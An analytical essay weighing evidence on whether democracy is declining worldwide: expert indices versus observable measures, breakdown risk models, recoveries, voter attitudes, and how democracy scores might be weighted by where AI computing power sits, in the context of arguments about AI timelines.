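None of the replies disputed Little and Meng's central finding that measures of electoral competition had not declined over the previous decade. The expert-based indices are consistent with this finding. Freedom House's ratings of electoral process have stayed roughly level since the mid-2000s, while its ratings of free expression, the rule of law and the right to organise have dropped. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the losses outside elections are real and how much they should count.

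Researchers also disagree about where the losses fell. Little and Meng report that Michael Miller, another contributor, finds recent decline concentrated in democracies. They reply that he compares trends without testing whether they differ, and that the trends look broadly similar to them. In their first article, they found that the fall in expert scores came, if anything, more from autocracies becoming harsher. Knutsen and colleagues find that most countries with clear declines since 2012 started with middling scores, and few started in the most democratic quarter. This matters for AI because the countries leading its development are not typical of the world, and losses in countries with middling scores may not affect them.

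Nobody has measured coder drift directly, but the predicted scores suggest a range for the true change in democracy. If the whole gap between V-Dem's ratings and the predictions is drift, the average country's true EDI score rose by about 0.01 between 2012 and 2022. If the whole gap reflects losses that observable facts miss, the score fell by about 0.04. The pattern across countries and subjects makes a real but modest fall more likely than none.

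Drift of this size would matter less for the population-weighted average, which has fallen by about 0.12 on the LDI since 2003. Marking every country 0.05 too low would explain less than half of that fall. The comparison is rough, because the two indices and periods differ and the errors may be uneven across countries. India, for example, has a large population, and V-Dem's experts rate it much lower than the observable facts would predict.

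Little and Meng place the burden of proof on those who claim a major decline. They call it an extraordinary claim that democracy has declined only in ways that objective measures don't capture. That claim would be extraordinary if their indicators covered most of what democracy requires. But the indicators include almost nothing about courts, censorship or the treatment of critics, so they are unlikely to show losses there. Little and Meng agree in their rejoinder that researchers should collect more facts on these subjects, such as attacks on judges. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a more sympathetic reply, argues that early claims of decline mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a retreat.

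They have a stronger case when they ask for ordinary standards of statistical proof. In 2020 the political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning described the fall in V-Dem's country average as tiny and well within its margin of error. The fall has since grown large enough to pass V-Dem's own test of statistical significance. This answers Skaaning's objection, but it doesn't rule out drift in experts' standards, because V-Dem's margin of error assumes that those standards have stayed the same.

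In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, Crasnow (2025) questions the search for indicators free of judgment. She compares measuring democracy to inventing the thermometer. Scientists could not check early thermometers against a known temperature, so they improved their instruments and theories together. In the same way, she argues, a democracy index is objective if it fits with theory, with what researchers observe and with the successful use of their results. For example, political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight each other, so an index under which they often did would need explaining.

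This is a sensible way to judge whether an index measures roughly the right thing, and an index that gave China a perfect score would fail. It is less useful for detecting drift. If researchers have come to believe that democracy is declining, an index that shows a decline will fit their theories whether or not they are right. Crasnow says that her account neither vindicates V-Dem nor shows whether democracy is eroding. She also points out that knowing how much a free press affects whether incumbents lose elections would do most to resolve the dispute. Nobody knows this with any precision. If the effect is large, steady rates of defeat are good evidence that the press has not lost much freedom, but if it is small, governments could silence many of their critics without changing Little and Meng's figures.

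The agreement about elections weakens one fear behind the argument that AI should come sooner, since up to about 2020 voters were removing governments about as often as they had two decades earlier. It does not address the fear that governments face weaker restraints while in office, which experts report but observable facts can neither confirm nor refute. A leader who gained control of advanced AI might need only a few years without such restraints to make the next election irrelevant.

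## Whether the decline will last

The argument for haste depends on a forecast that democracy will keep declining, and past decline is a poor basis for that forecast if countries often change direction. Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the draft of an article published in 2023, named Hungary and Brazil as well-known cases of backsliding, and South Korea and Armenia as neglected cases of improvement. By the end of 2025, Hungary was still declining, but the other three had changed direction. According to Nord and colleagues, Brazil is recovering and Armenia has been declining since 2020. South Korea went through a decline that ended in 2023, and its democracy then survived a president's attempt to impose martial law.

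A better forecast would use the reasons why democracies fail, or the record of how earlier declines ended. Researchers have tried both.

### Why so many new democracies failed

Levitsky and Way argued in 2015 that the end of the Cold War had raised expectations too high, so ordinary disappointments looked like a global retreat. Treisman agrees. People who assumed in the 1990s that liberal democracy had beaten its rivals were bound to be disappointed when it merely stopped spreading.

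He also offers a way to test whether the failures since then were surprising. A wave of democratization includes some countries where democracy has poor prospects because incomes are low, administrations are weak and people have little experience of elections. Democracy will later fail in some of these countries even if global conditions have not made it harder to sustain.

Treisman used data up to 1999 to estimate how often democracies broke down at different levels of income and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to administer its territory and enforce its decisions. He then calculated a hazard for every democracy in each year from 2000 to 2018. The hazard is the probability that a democracy breaks down in a given year if it has survived until then. The sum of these hazards is the expected number of breakdowns for the period.

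| Measure of democracy | Breakdowns expected, 2000–2018 | Breakdowns recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| Freedom House's "Free" status | 24 | 22 |
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | 30 | 31 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 |

(The Lexical Index records whether countries meet certain thresholds, such as competitive elections in which nearly all adults can vote.)

On three of the four measures, the new democracies failed about as often as similar countries had before, but on V-Dem's they failed twice as often. Treisman can raise the number of breakdowns predicted for V-Dem's data to 46 by adding economic growth, the starting level of democracy, years of democratic experience and earlier breakdowns to the model. However, the same additions make the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many failures, and a model that fits is easier to find when the answer is already known. The 21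 extra breakdowns in V-Dem's data could be real losses that the other measures miss, or they could partly result from experts becoming stricter.

If Treisman's explanation is right, the decline should slow on its own, because the weakest democracies fail first and those that remain are richer and more experienced. The published article, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), concludes that "the fear of a global slide into autocracy appears premature".

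The latest data fit less well with the view that democracy is failing mainly in countries that were never ready for it. Ten countries joined V-Dem's list of autocratizers in the 2026 edition, and six of them were well-off democracies: Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Kaufman (2025) raises the more basic objection that studies of survival count only outright breakdowns and leave out a much larger number of episodes in which democracy weakens but survives. Kaufman accepts that collapse has been "far from catastrophic", and objects to the scope of the studies rather than their results. The objection is serious for any argument about AI, because a leader can escape the control of courts and legislatures while the country remains a democracy. Treisman's own figures, which Kaufman quotes, show that the share of countries that are liberal democracies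 fell from 24% in 2010 to 19% about a decade later. In V-Dem's 2026 edition, 31 of 179 countries (17%) are liberal democracies.

The countries that lost democracy were also more populous than those that gained it. Between 2000 and 2020, by V-Dem's classification, 19 autocracies became democracies and 15 democracies became autocracies. Treisman points out that the new democracies had about 370 million inhabitants and the new autocracies almost two billion.

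### Wealth and age as protection

Rich democracies and old ones have rarely failed. In Treisman's model of Polity's scores, doubling a country's income per person is associated with a hazard of breakdown about 35% lower, and each extra percentage point of economic growth with a hazard about 8% lower. Nearly two thirds of the breakdowns in V-Dem's data, and almost three quarters of those in Polity's, happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 per person.

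*Global Challenges to Democracy* groups Treisman with Levitsky and Way's 2023 work and Brownlee and Miao's *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), all of which it says find breakdown largely confined to less developed countries. Brownlee and Miao also warn against comparisons with the 1920s and 1930s. They see real parallels, such as demagogues who use elections to concentrate power, but point out that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany are notorious because they were so exceptional. In a reply, *The Danger is Real* (2022), the political scientist Yascha Mounk accuses them of reviving a long-dead consensus instead of seriously examining current backsliding.

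The historical evidence for the sceptics' view is striking but limited. Treisman finds that, foreign occupation aside, no democracy had failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years of democracy. (Polity coded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, but Treisman excludes this case because he thinks the coding broke Polity's own rules.) The richest democracy to fail was Hungary in 2018, only three years before he wrote. Few countries have been that rich for long, so there have been few chances for such a democracy to fail.

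Treisman estimates that a country with America's income and history had a yearly risk of democratic breakdown of about 1 in 170 on Freedom House's measure, 1 in 1,400 on V-Dem's, 1 in 2,500 on Polity's and 1 in 5 million on the Lexical Index. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, and the wide range between them supports his warning. But all of them are low, and no democracy in the Polity data had failed with an estimated risk as low as America's.

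The model also gives low odds to collapses that happened. Treisman puts Chile's hazard in 1972, the year before its coup, at 11%. Germany's hazard in 1932 was about half that, so the model would have given the Weimar Republic roughly a 95% chance of surviving the next year. Such a model can estimate how often democracy fails in a certain kind of country, but it doesn't account for who is running for office or what they intend to do.

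At the end of 2025, V-Dem reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, which tested the claim that rich, old democracies are safe. Treisman had also modelled the risk of losing liberal-democracy status and judged the recent American risk extremely low on every measure. At the time, the richest country to have lost that status was Poland, at $25,000 per person, and the one that had held it longest was Portugal, after 44 years. The United States had an income of $55,000 per person in 2018 and had been a liberal democracy for half a century.

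If V-Dem's experts are right, the forecast has failed for liberal democracy but not yet for democracy as such. V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy, and places it in the grey zone where it could belong to the higher category. Stanford University's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited* summarises a talk in which Treisman himself called an American breakdown very unlikely but thought a loss of democratic quality "quite plausible". So a democracy's wealth and age may protect its elections much better than its courts and legislatures.

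*Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that political scientists would have seen the danger, including in the United States, if they had paid more attention to history and to older theories of democratic stability. This is easier to say in hindsight, and the essay concedes that few people predicted today's difficulties.

### How often countries recover

V-Dem researchers Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, looked for episodes since 1900 in which autocratization was linked to a return towards democracy that began within five years of the decline ending. They called these "democratic turnarounds", and V-Dem now calls them U-turns.

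The success rate depends on which declines they count.

| Episodes of autocratization | Share that became U-turns |
|---|---|
| All, 1900–2023 | 52% (102 of 198) |
| Those that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | 46%, after democracy had broken down |
| Those that began in democracies, last 30 years | 42%, after democracy had broken down |
| Only those in which democracy broke down, last 30 years | 54% |

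The first row comes from Nord (2025) and includes dictatorships that became harsher and then milder. Thailand, for example, has relaxed since its last period of military rule, but V-Dem has classified it as an autocracy throughout. The other rows, from V-Dem, are more relevant to democratic backsliding. They show that a democracy in decline usually breaks down, and recovers soon afterwards about half the time. The two recent figures together imply that about 78% of declining democracies broke down.

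Stopping a decline before democracy breaks down is much less common. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, which summarizes the same research on a European Commission website, puts the share at 11% since 1900, with most cases in the last 30 years.

V-Dem describes recovery after breakdown as increasingly common. The table does not clearly support this, since 42% of recent declines in democracies ended in such a recovery, compared with 46% over the whole period. But recent declines have had less time to reverse, so the true rate may have risen.

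In most of the U-turns that followed a breakdown, countries halted and reversed the decline within about five years of its start. This is some comfort to anyone worried that advanced AI will arrive during such a decline, unless AI itself prevents the recovery.

The political scientists Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr replied in 2025 that most recoveries do not last. They found that nearly 90% of countries that had made a "U-turn" since 1994, from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, failed to hold their regained level of democracy for five years after the turnaround ended. They suggest that many U-turns are just swings in unstable countries. One reason recoveries fail is that a short spell of authoritarian rule leaves behind repressive laws and other changes that later governments find hard to remove or convenient to keep.

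The 90% figure sounds worse than it is, because a country can slip below a recent high without losing democracy again. The way researchers date a recovery may also exaggerate the problem. V-Dem ends a period of democratization in the last year the country was still improving. If Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr use similar dates, they start measuring at a peak, and most countries will be somewhat lower a few years after a peak. Their finding is good evidence that recovering countries seldom keep all their gains, but weaker evidence that they return to autocracy.

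The 2026 data include many cases of both recovery and relapse. Of the 18 countries that Nord and colleagues list as democratizing, ten are U-turns, meaning they had recently been autocratizing. All three countries that joined the list in 2025, Botswana, Guatemala and Mauritius, are recovering from earlier declines. Of the 44 autocratizing countries, 20 had recently been democratizing, a pattern V-Dem calls a Bell-turn. Fourteen of those 20 were democracies at some point in the episode, and only four still are.

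V-Dem's count of ten U-turns includes at least one country, Zambia, whose recovery is already failing. Zambia had become an autocracy by 2013. An opposition candidate, Hakainde Hichilema, won the presidency in 2021, and V-Dem classified the country as a democracy again from 2022. His government then attacked press freedom and other rights, and by 2025 Zambia had fallen back to just below the threshold for a democracy. V-Dem still lists it as a U-turn because it does not record a new breakdown until a country has held a national election as an autocracy.

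Much of the current movement toward or away from democracy is in countries that have shifted before, so it is risky to extrapolate from a recent trend in any one of them. It also means that many apparent gains will only restore the level of democracy a country had ten years ago.

### Poland, Brazil and Hungary

Poland and Brazil both turned back before democracy had broken down, and in both the turn came through an election that the government lost.

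The Law and Justice party governed Poland from 2015 until a coalition under Donald Tusk replaced it after the 2023 election. Poland's LDI has risen by 0.228 since 2022, one of the largest current recoveries. It is still below its 2015 level because the new government has found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo.

Brazil's decline began with the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 and accelerated after voters elected Jair Bolsonaro in 2018. In 2022 he lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whom nine parties supported. Brazil has since regained 0.164 on the LDI, and its courts have barred Bolsonaro from office and convicted him of attempting a coup. But Nord and colleagues describe the country as deeply polarized, and they wrote in March 2026 that the election later that year would be decisive. More than half of all people in democratizing countries live in Brazil, so a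 relapse there would more than halve the already small share of the world's population that lives in such countries.

Hungary declined for much longer. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, and V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Its LDI has fallen by 0.451 since 2009, the largest drop in any country now autocratizing.

Orbán's party, Fidesz, had also made itself harder to vote out. Before the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, *The Economist* calculated that the main opposition party, Tisza, needed to beat Fidesz by about six percentage points to win a majority of seats (cited in Re: Russia, *Autocracy 2025*, 2026). Most polls had Tisza ahead by 8 to 13 points, while pollsters close to the government had Fidesz ahead by 5 to 11. So the electoral system gave Fidesz a large advantage, but a sufficiently unpopular government could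 still lose.

V-Dem's 2026 edition stops at the end of 2025, so it contains no evidence about what the vote changed. An election can remove a government in a day, but V-Dem records a U-turn only after a country's electoral score has risen by more than a tenth of the scale. To return to its 2009 level, Hungary would have to gain about twice as much on the LDI as Poland has gained so far. Hungary's former government also had twice as long as Poland's to place its own people in the courts and the regulators.

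### Whether the wave has peaked

V-Dem counted 50 autocratizing countries in 2021 and 44 in 2025. Re: Russia calculates from Freedom House's figures that an average of 69 countries a year lost ground between 2015 and 2020, compared with 52 a year in the five years since. But the latest two years were worse than the three before them. Freedom House recorded 60 declines in 2024 and 54 in 2025, and the five-year average of 52 implies that the previous three years averaged about 49.

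Nord and colleagues are also reluctant to say that the wave of autocratization has peaked. The count for 2025 may still rise, as the 2021 count did. And a country can leave the list of autocratizing countries because it has become a stable autocracy, as Russia and Turkey have. The researchers see good news in only four of the 11 episodes that dropped off the list in the 2026 edition.

A lasting recovery would also require more countries to become democratic. The number of countries democratizing fell from 73 in 1992 to 18 in 2012 and has hardly changed since. Unless that number rose, democracy would stagnate rather than recover, even if breakdowns became rarer.

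According to Nord and colleagues, V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, finds the present wave of democratic decline worse than the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. According to Re: Russia, he also finds that it is moving much more slowly than the reversals of the twentieth century and usually produces less violent and less firmly established dictatorships. Both can be true if more countries are declining, but each more gradually.

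Slow decline gives oppositions more elections in which to stop it, as they did in Poland and Brazil. But it can also last longer, because no single event provokes people to resist. Neither of the first two reverse waves lasted more than 20 years by Huntington's dates. V-Dem dates the present one from 2000, so it has already outlasted both. Two earlier cases, one of which ended with a world war, are a weak guide to how long this one will last.

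### Forecasts and their record

Few researchers have published forecasts of democracy that others could later check. In 2019, Richard Morgan, Andreas Beger and Adam Glynn produced one for V-Dem, using machine learning and about 450 variables to estimate each country's risk of dropping to a lower regime type in 2019 or 2020. Treisman compared their estimates with what happened and with predictions from his own much simpler models.

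| What happened in 2019–2020 | Number | On Morgan and colleagues' list of the 20 most at risk | On Treisman's list of the 20 most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral democracies that became autocracies | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Liberal democracies that lost that status | 4 | 3 | 4 |

V-Dem counted a little over 90 democracies at the time, so the two lists of 20 in each column covered more than two fifths of them, and the same number of names drawn at random would have included about five of the 11 failures. Morgan and colleagues' lists included six and Treisman's included eight, although Treisman ran his test after the events, using only earlier data. Eleven failures are too few to show that either method is much better than chance, or that the simple method is better than the complicated one.

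Over longer periods, Treisman's models rank countries fairly well. A common test pairs a democracy that failed with one that did not, and measures how often the model gave the failed one the higher risk. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 2000 to 2018, his models score between 0.76 and 0.82. But the version using V-Dem's data scores 0.78 and still predicts fewer than half of the breakdowns in that data. A forecast of the world trend depends on how many democracies will fail, and a model can be badly wrong about that number even if it correctly identifies which countries are fragile.

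The 2000–2018 test was also easier than real forecasting, because Treisman gave the models each country's actual income and state capacity for each year. A forecaster in 1999 would have had to guess those too. None of these models predicts the world's average level of democracy, the subject of most of the public argument.

### Two, ten and fifty years

Over the next two years, global democracy will probably stay near its current level, with slightly more decline than recovery. Episodes of autocratization usually last several years, and far more countries are in one than are democratizing. The average country's democracy score would barely change, but an election in a populous country could move the population-weighted average in either direction.

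Over ten years the direction is much less certain. Many of the countries now declining will probably have stopped, and about half of the democracies that break down may have begun to recover, while other countries will have started to decline. V-Dem counted 40 breakdowns in 19 years, or roughly 2% of democracies a year. If that rate continued and all democracies faced the same risk, about a fifth would break down at least once in ten years. The risk falls mostly on poor and young democracies, so the rate for rich, old ones should be far lower. The survival models have so far been poor at predicting whether those countries will also keep effective courts and legislatures.

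This supports the argument for haste most strongly over short delays, but democracy has little time to change during them. The support is weakest over long delays, when democracy could change a lot, for better or worse.

The recent decline is almost no help in predicting how democracy will fare over the next fifty years. The number of democracies has more than doubled since 1975, a period that included both the largest advance on record and the present reversal. Growing wealth is a mild reason for optimism. If incomes grew by 2% a year, they would rise about 2.7-fold in fifty years, and in Treisman's Polity model an increase of that size is associated with a yearly risk of breakdown almost half as high. But researchers still disagree about whether wealth itself keeps democracies alive, and small differences in yearly risk add up over that long. If the yearly risk in the United States stayed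 at Treisman's Polity estimate for fifty years, the chance of a breakdown would be about 2%. If it stayed at his Freedom House estimate, the chance of losing "Free" status would be about 26%.

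## What a decline in democracy says about people's values

A country can lose its democracy without its people having stopped caring about it, because how a country is governed, what its people value and what its rulers value can change separately. Voters angry about a recession can replace a tolerant leader with a ruthless one. A population can also lose patience with elections years before any politician takes advantage of it. So even if democracy keeps declining, the argument for haste needs some further reason to think that AI would then serve worse values.

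V-Dem and Freedom House rate only how countries are governed. Evidence about the values of citizens and rulers comes from opinion surveys and experiments.

### Leaders who act without public demand

In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), the political scientist Larry Bartels argues that leaders, rather than citizens, have driven the erosion of democracy in Europe. CDDRL's *Democracy Erodes from the Top*, a summary of a talk he gave at Stanford University, describes his evidence from nine rounds of a survey in 23 European countries between 2002 and 2019. Over those years, Europeans' trust in politicians, support for European integration and satisfaction with democracy hardly changed, despite a severe economic crisis and much talk of a populist wave.

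Attitudes to immigrants improved in most places. In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Larry Bartels Says Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), Bartels attributes this mostly to younger people, who are more relaxed about immigration, gradually replacing their elders. He thinks right-wing populist parties gained seats because their leaders became better at winning over people who already agreed with them. Tolerance of outsiders, a value many people would want AI to preserve, was therefore growing while anti-immigration parties gained seats.

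Hungary is one of Bartels's main examples. By 2010 a corruption scandal had ruined the governing party, and Viktor Orbán's Fidesz was the obvious alternative. Orbán did not campaign as an authoritarian. His party won 53% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution. He moved against the courts and the media only after that victory. According to BTI's 2026 report on Hungary, Fidesz also exploited widespread dissatisfaction with how Hungarian democracy worked. This account gives public opinion a larger role than Bartels does, though people can be unhappy with how their democracy works without wanting less of it.

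Bartels adds that politicians commonly try to make themselves hard to remove. Party bosses in many American cities did this, as did some of the reformers who replaced them. On this view, Orbán's aims may have been less unusual than the power his two-thirds majority gave him.

The European surveys end in 2019, and their findings may not apply to the United States. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Bartels's research in the United States found that large numbers of Republicans would tolerate anti-democratic measures. That alone does not show that their support for democracy had fallen.

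### Voters who put party or policy first

Even if leaders start eroding democracy, voters can often stop them by voting them out. Asking people whether they support democracy is a poor way to find out if they would do so. As the political scientist Milan Svolik points out in *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), these questions don't show what people will do when acting on their principles requires a sacrifice.

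Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether people would vote against a candidate they otherwise preferred if that candidate took an undemocratic position. In 2018 they asked 1,691 Americans to choose between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature in each of 16 contests. The candidates' age, race, party, policies and other characteristics varied at random. In many of the contests, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or telling the governor to ignore rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. The opponent's profile included a harmless detail instead, such as having served on a scheduling committee.

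Because the other characteristics were random, the average difference in support measures the effect of the undemocratic position.

| Candidate | Support with a neutral position | Support with an undemocratic position | Share of supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any candidate | 50.0% | 38.3% | 23% |
| Respondent's own party, against the other party | 63.1% | 54.8% | 13% |
| Other party, against the respondent's own | 37.0% | 24.4% | 34% |

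The average candidate lost about 12 percentage points of the vote by taking an undemocratic position. But only about one in eight people who would have backed their own party's candidate switched to the opponent, and respondents punished the other party's candidates much more for the same behaviour. In contests where the candidates' parties and policies were combined as they typically are in real elections, the loss fell to 3.5 points. That would defeat a candidate who was otherwise going to win 52% of the vote, but not one who was going to win 55%.

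Respondents mostly understood what they were tolerating, since the vast majority had correctly rated these practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier. They objected to the practices but cared more about other things. Graham and Svolik estimate that democracy had a weight of about 18% in people's choices, compared with 33% for social policy, 27% for economic policy and 22% for party. Respondents also punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or for underpaying their taxes than for undemocratic practices.

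A real election gave a similar result. The day before a 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by absentee ballot and could not have known about the assault. Graham and Svolik compared how the Republican vote had changed since 2016 among these absentee voters and among people who voted on election day. The assault reduced Gianforte's support only in politically moderate precincts, and he won. Assaulting a reporter is not quite an attack on democratic institutions, but the result makes it less likely that respondents were lenient only because the candidates were imaginary.

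### Why voters can become more lenient without changing their values

Graham and Svolik also offer a model of how voters choose. With a single policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is:

**−α × (distance between the voter's and the candidate's positions)² − δ × M**

Here *α* is how much the voter cares about policy and *δ* is how much the voter cares about democracy. *M* is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 otherwise. If one of two candidates becomes undemocratic, that candidate loses the supporters whose views lie close to the midpoint between the two. "Close" means within this distance:

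**δ / (2 × α × gap between the candidates' positions)**

Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from −1 to 1, and *δ* is a quarter of *α*. If the candidates stand at −0.2 and 0.2, the undemocratic candidate loses every voter on their own side within about 0.31 of the midpoint, or 16% of all voters. If the candidates move apart to −0.4 and 0.4, that range halves and only 8% desert. Voters care about democracy as much as before, but electing the other candidate now means accepting policies they like much less. The experiment fits this prediction, since fewer people deserted undemocratic candidates when the two candidates' policies were further apart.

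Polarization could therefore make voters more lenient without making their values worse. The experiment can't show whether American values got worse, because it measured them only in 2018. Bartels points to studies going back more than half a century in which Americans endorsed democratic norms but made few political sacrifices for them. If he is right, this weak commitment is much older than the democratic recession.

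Later research has found that people are more willing to punish undemocratic behaviour in some settings, and that their motives are more complicated than earlier work suggested. *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* (Scoggins 2022) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people reliably punish such behaviour on average, but that the average hides different results in an important subset of contests. An average can mislead because, in Graham and Svolik's figures, voters from a candidate's own party are far more forgiving than the electorate as a whole.

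Huang, Lovett and Helmke tested whether experiments with only one race understate voters' willingness to punish undemocratic candidates. Americans usually vote for several offices at once, so they can reject an undemocratic candidate and still support their party for other offices. The penalty for undemocratic candidates was 11% with one race, close to Graham and Svolik's figure, and 17.9% with several. Data from the 2022 midterm elections were consistent with this. The result is less reassuring if one office is far more powerful than the rest, because voters may be least willing to give up their party's candidate for that office.

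Some voters may not see a trade-off. A study of Polish voters, described in *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* (Dolan, 2025), found that people have different ideas of what democracy means, which influence whether they recognise or excuse violations of it. Someone who thinks a majority may do as it likes could approve of a president ignoring the courts and still sincerely call themselves a democrat.

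### Whether politicians are more committed than voters

An older school of political science held that politicians would protect democracy from an intolerant public. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, tested this in five experiments with about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. The politicians gave more democratic answers to abstract questions, such as whether a majority must respect the rights of a minority. But they were about as willing as the public to entrench their own party's power.

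Three of the experiments described the same situation to everyone and varied only whether the respondent's party was in the majority, which separates principle from self-interest. The other two measured what people would give up to uphold fair competition. Local officials appeared to care more about their party winning the next presidential election than about opposing a ban on their rivals running for statewide office, but they put fair competition ahead of their own salaries.

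Bram studied state and local politicians, and the results do not show whether politicians have become less principled over time. But they make it hard to argue that democracy works because its leaders have better values than everyone else. Bram concludes that limits on what a majority can do offer more protection than the attitudes of either politicians or the public.

### Support for democracy and satisfaction with it

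Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys opinion across Africa, finds that people often want democracy but distrust the version they have. In its 2024 results, published by allAfrica, 66% of people across 39 countries preferred democracy to any other system, and they wanted more democratic government than they were getting. Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don't trust commissions* (2026) finds that people also want elections but distrust the bodies that run them. Dissatisfaction with democracy can therefore come from people who want a better one.

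However, support for democracy has also fallen. In the 30 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed consistently over a decade, it dropped by 7 percentage points, and opposition to military rule dropped by 11. That opposition fell most in Mali (40 points) and Burkina Faso (36 points), both countries where soldiers have seized power. Institutions and public commitment to democracy both weakened there, but the figures do not show which caused the other. People living under a junta may also hesitate to criticise military rule to an interviewer.

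### Hungary and South Africa

In Hungary, institutions deteriorated while people continued to say they wanted democracy. GLOBSEC's *Voices of Central and Eastern Europe*, a survey of ten EU countries conducted while Orbán was in power, found that 81% of Hungarians had a favourable view of liberal democracy, according to Courrier d'Europe centrale's *Les Hongrois sont très attachés à la démocratie libérale, selon Globsec*.

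That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Bartels notes that people in China and the United States give similar answers in surveys about how important democracy is and how democratic their own country is. In Hungary, satisfaction with how democracy was working rose between Orbán's return to power and 2019, as did satisfaction with the economy. In a survey republished in AllSides' *Hungarians differ in their evaluations of democracy under Orban’s leadership* (2022), 38% said the country had become less democratic under Orbán, but a third said it had become more democratic. Many Hungarians who valued democracy apparently thought they still had it.

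Hungarians' behaviour is better evidence of what they value. Record crowds defied the government's ban on Budapest Pride in 2025, according to *World Report 2026; Hungary* (2026). In April 2026 nearly 80% of voters turned out, the highest turnout since the end of communism, and they removed Orbán. The opposition party Tisza won 138 of 199 seats on a preliminary count, according to The Indian Express' *What's next for Péter Magyar*. Bartels had predicted in 2023 that voters would eventually remove the government despite its advantages. But Tisza had promised to revive the economy, fight corruption and improve public services, so its victory does not prove that people voted mainly to save democracy.

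South Africa is closer to the opposite case, in which democratic institutions keep working while public support for democracy falls. In 2024 the African National Congress, which had governed since the end of apartheid, lost its majority and agreed to share power, as a ruling party in a democracy should. Yet Afrobarometer's *Democracy and its discontented* finds that only 49% of South Africans preferred democracy to other systems in 2025, down from 72% in 2011. The share who disapproved of military rule had fallen from 75% in 2000 to 42%. Only 14% both supported democracy and rejected military, one-party and one-person rule.

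Afrobarometer's *Democracy on shaky ground in South Africa* finds that most South Africans still favour elections, that most still reject one-party rule and one-person rule when asked about each separately, and that support for democracy has been rising since 2021. It also reports that 44% of the labour force aged 15 to 34 is unemployed, so some respondents may be judging what democratic governments have delivered. Whatever the reason, a general who seized power there would probably meet less public resistance than in 2000, and a democracy index would give little warning of it.

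### Control over whose values count

Democracy scores are therefore a poor guide to what people value. The premise that democratic decline worsens the values guiding AI holds mainly in a weaker form: fewer people get to decide whose values guide AI.

That weaker form can still support a strong preference for democracy, because courts, legislatures and elections force leaders to compromise with people who want different things. Leaders who escape those restraints may also have worse values than the average citizen, because people who are willing to break rules can escape more easily. Bram found that committed ideologues and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening were the most willing to entrench their own party.

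Loss of control could also damage public values if it lasts long enough. In Hungary, hostility to immigrants was barely related to support for Fidesz in 2010. The two became linked only after Orbán, already in office, began campaigning against refugees in 2015. A government that controls schools and broadcasting for decades might change public values much more. The European surveys cover 17 years, which is too short to rule this out. The stronger form of the premise is therefore more plausible for a delay of a generation than for a delay of five years.

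## Which governments matter when advanced AI arrives

A world average of democracy includes many governments that will have almost no say over transformative AI. Brazil's democratic recovery affects more than 200 million people, but no Brazilian company is close to building the most advanced AI systems. Nearly all of those systems come from a few companies in the United States and China. In the delay formula, *p* therefore depends mainly on how the US and Chinese governments change and on which country is ahead in AI.

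### Where the computing power is

Companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run advanced AI, so the location of the chips is a rough guide to which governments could control it. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

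Ownership of computing power is just as lopsided. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other American companies hold part of the rest, so American law probably applies to more computing power than is located in the United States.

China is a distant second to the United States in AI computing power. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025,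 roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A country's share of the world's AI chips is an imperfect measure of its chance of controlling transformative AI. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A country with a tenth of the chips could have much more or much less than a tenth of the chance of developing transformative AI first. Chip shares also leave out governments that influence the supply of chips, such as those of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

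### An index weighted by computing power

Neither V-Dem nor Epoch AI publishes a democracy index weighted by computing power, but readers can calculate a rough one by multiplying each country's LDI by its share of the chips and adding up the results.

The illustration below uses approximate scores. The United States gets 0.75 for 2024 and, after the 24% fall that V-Dem reported, 0.57 for 2025. China, which Nord and colleagues place among the lowest-scoring countries in the world, gets 0.04. The remaining 18% of computing power is split between democracies and autocracies in unknown proportions, so the illustration assumes an average score of 0.50 for it.

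| Location | Share of computing power | LDI in 2025 | Share × LDI | Share × LDI with the American score back at its 2024 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
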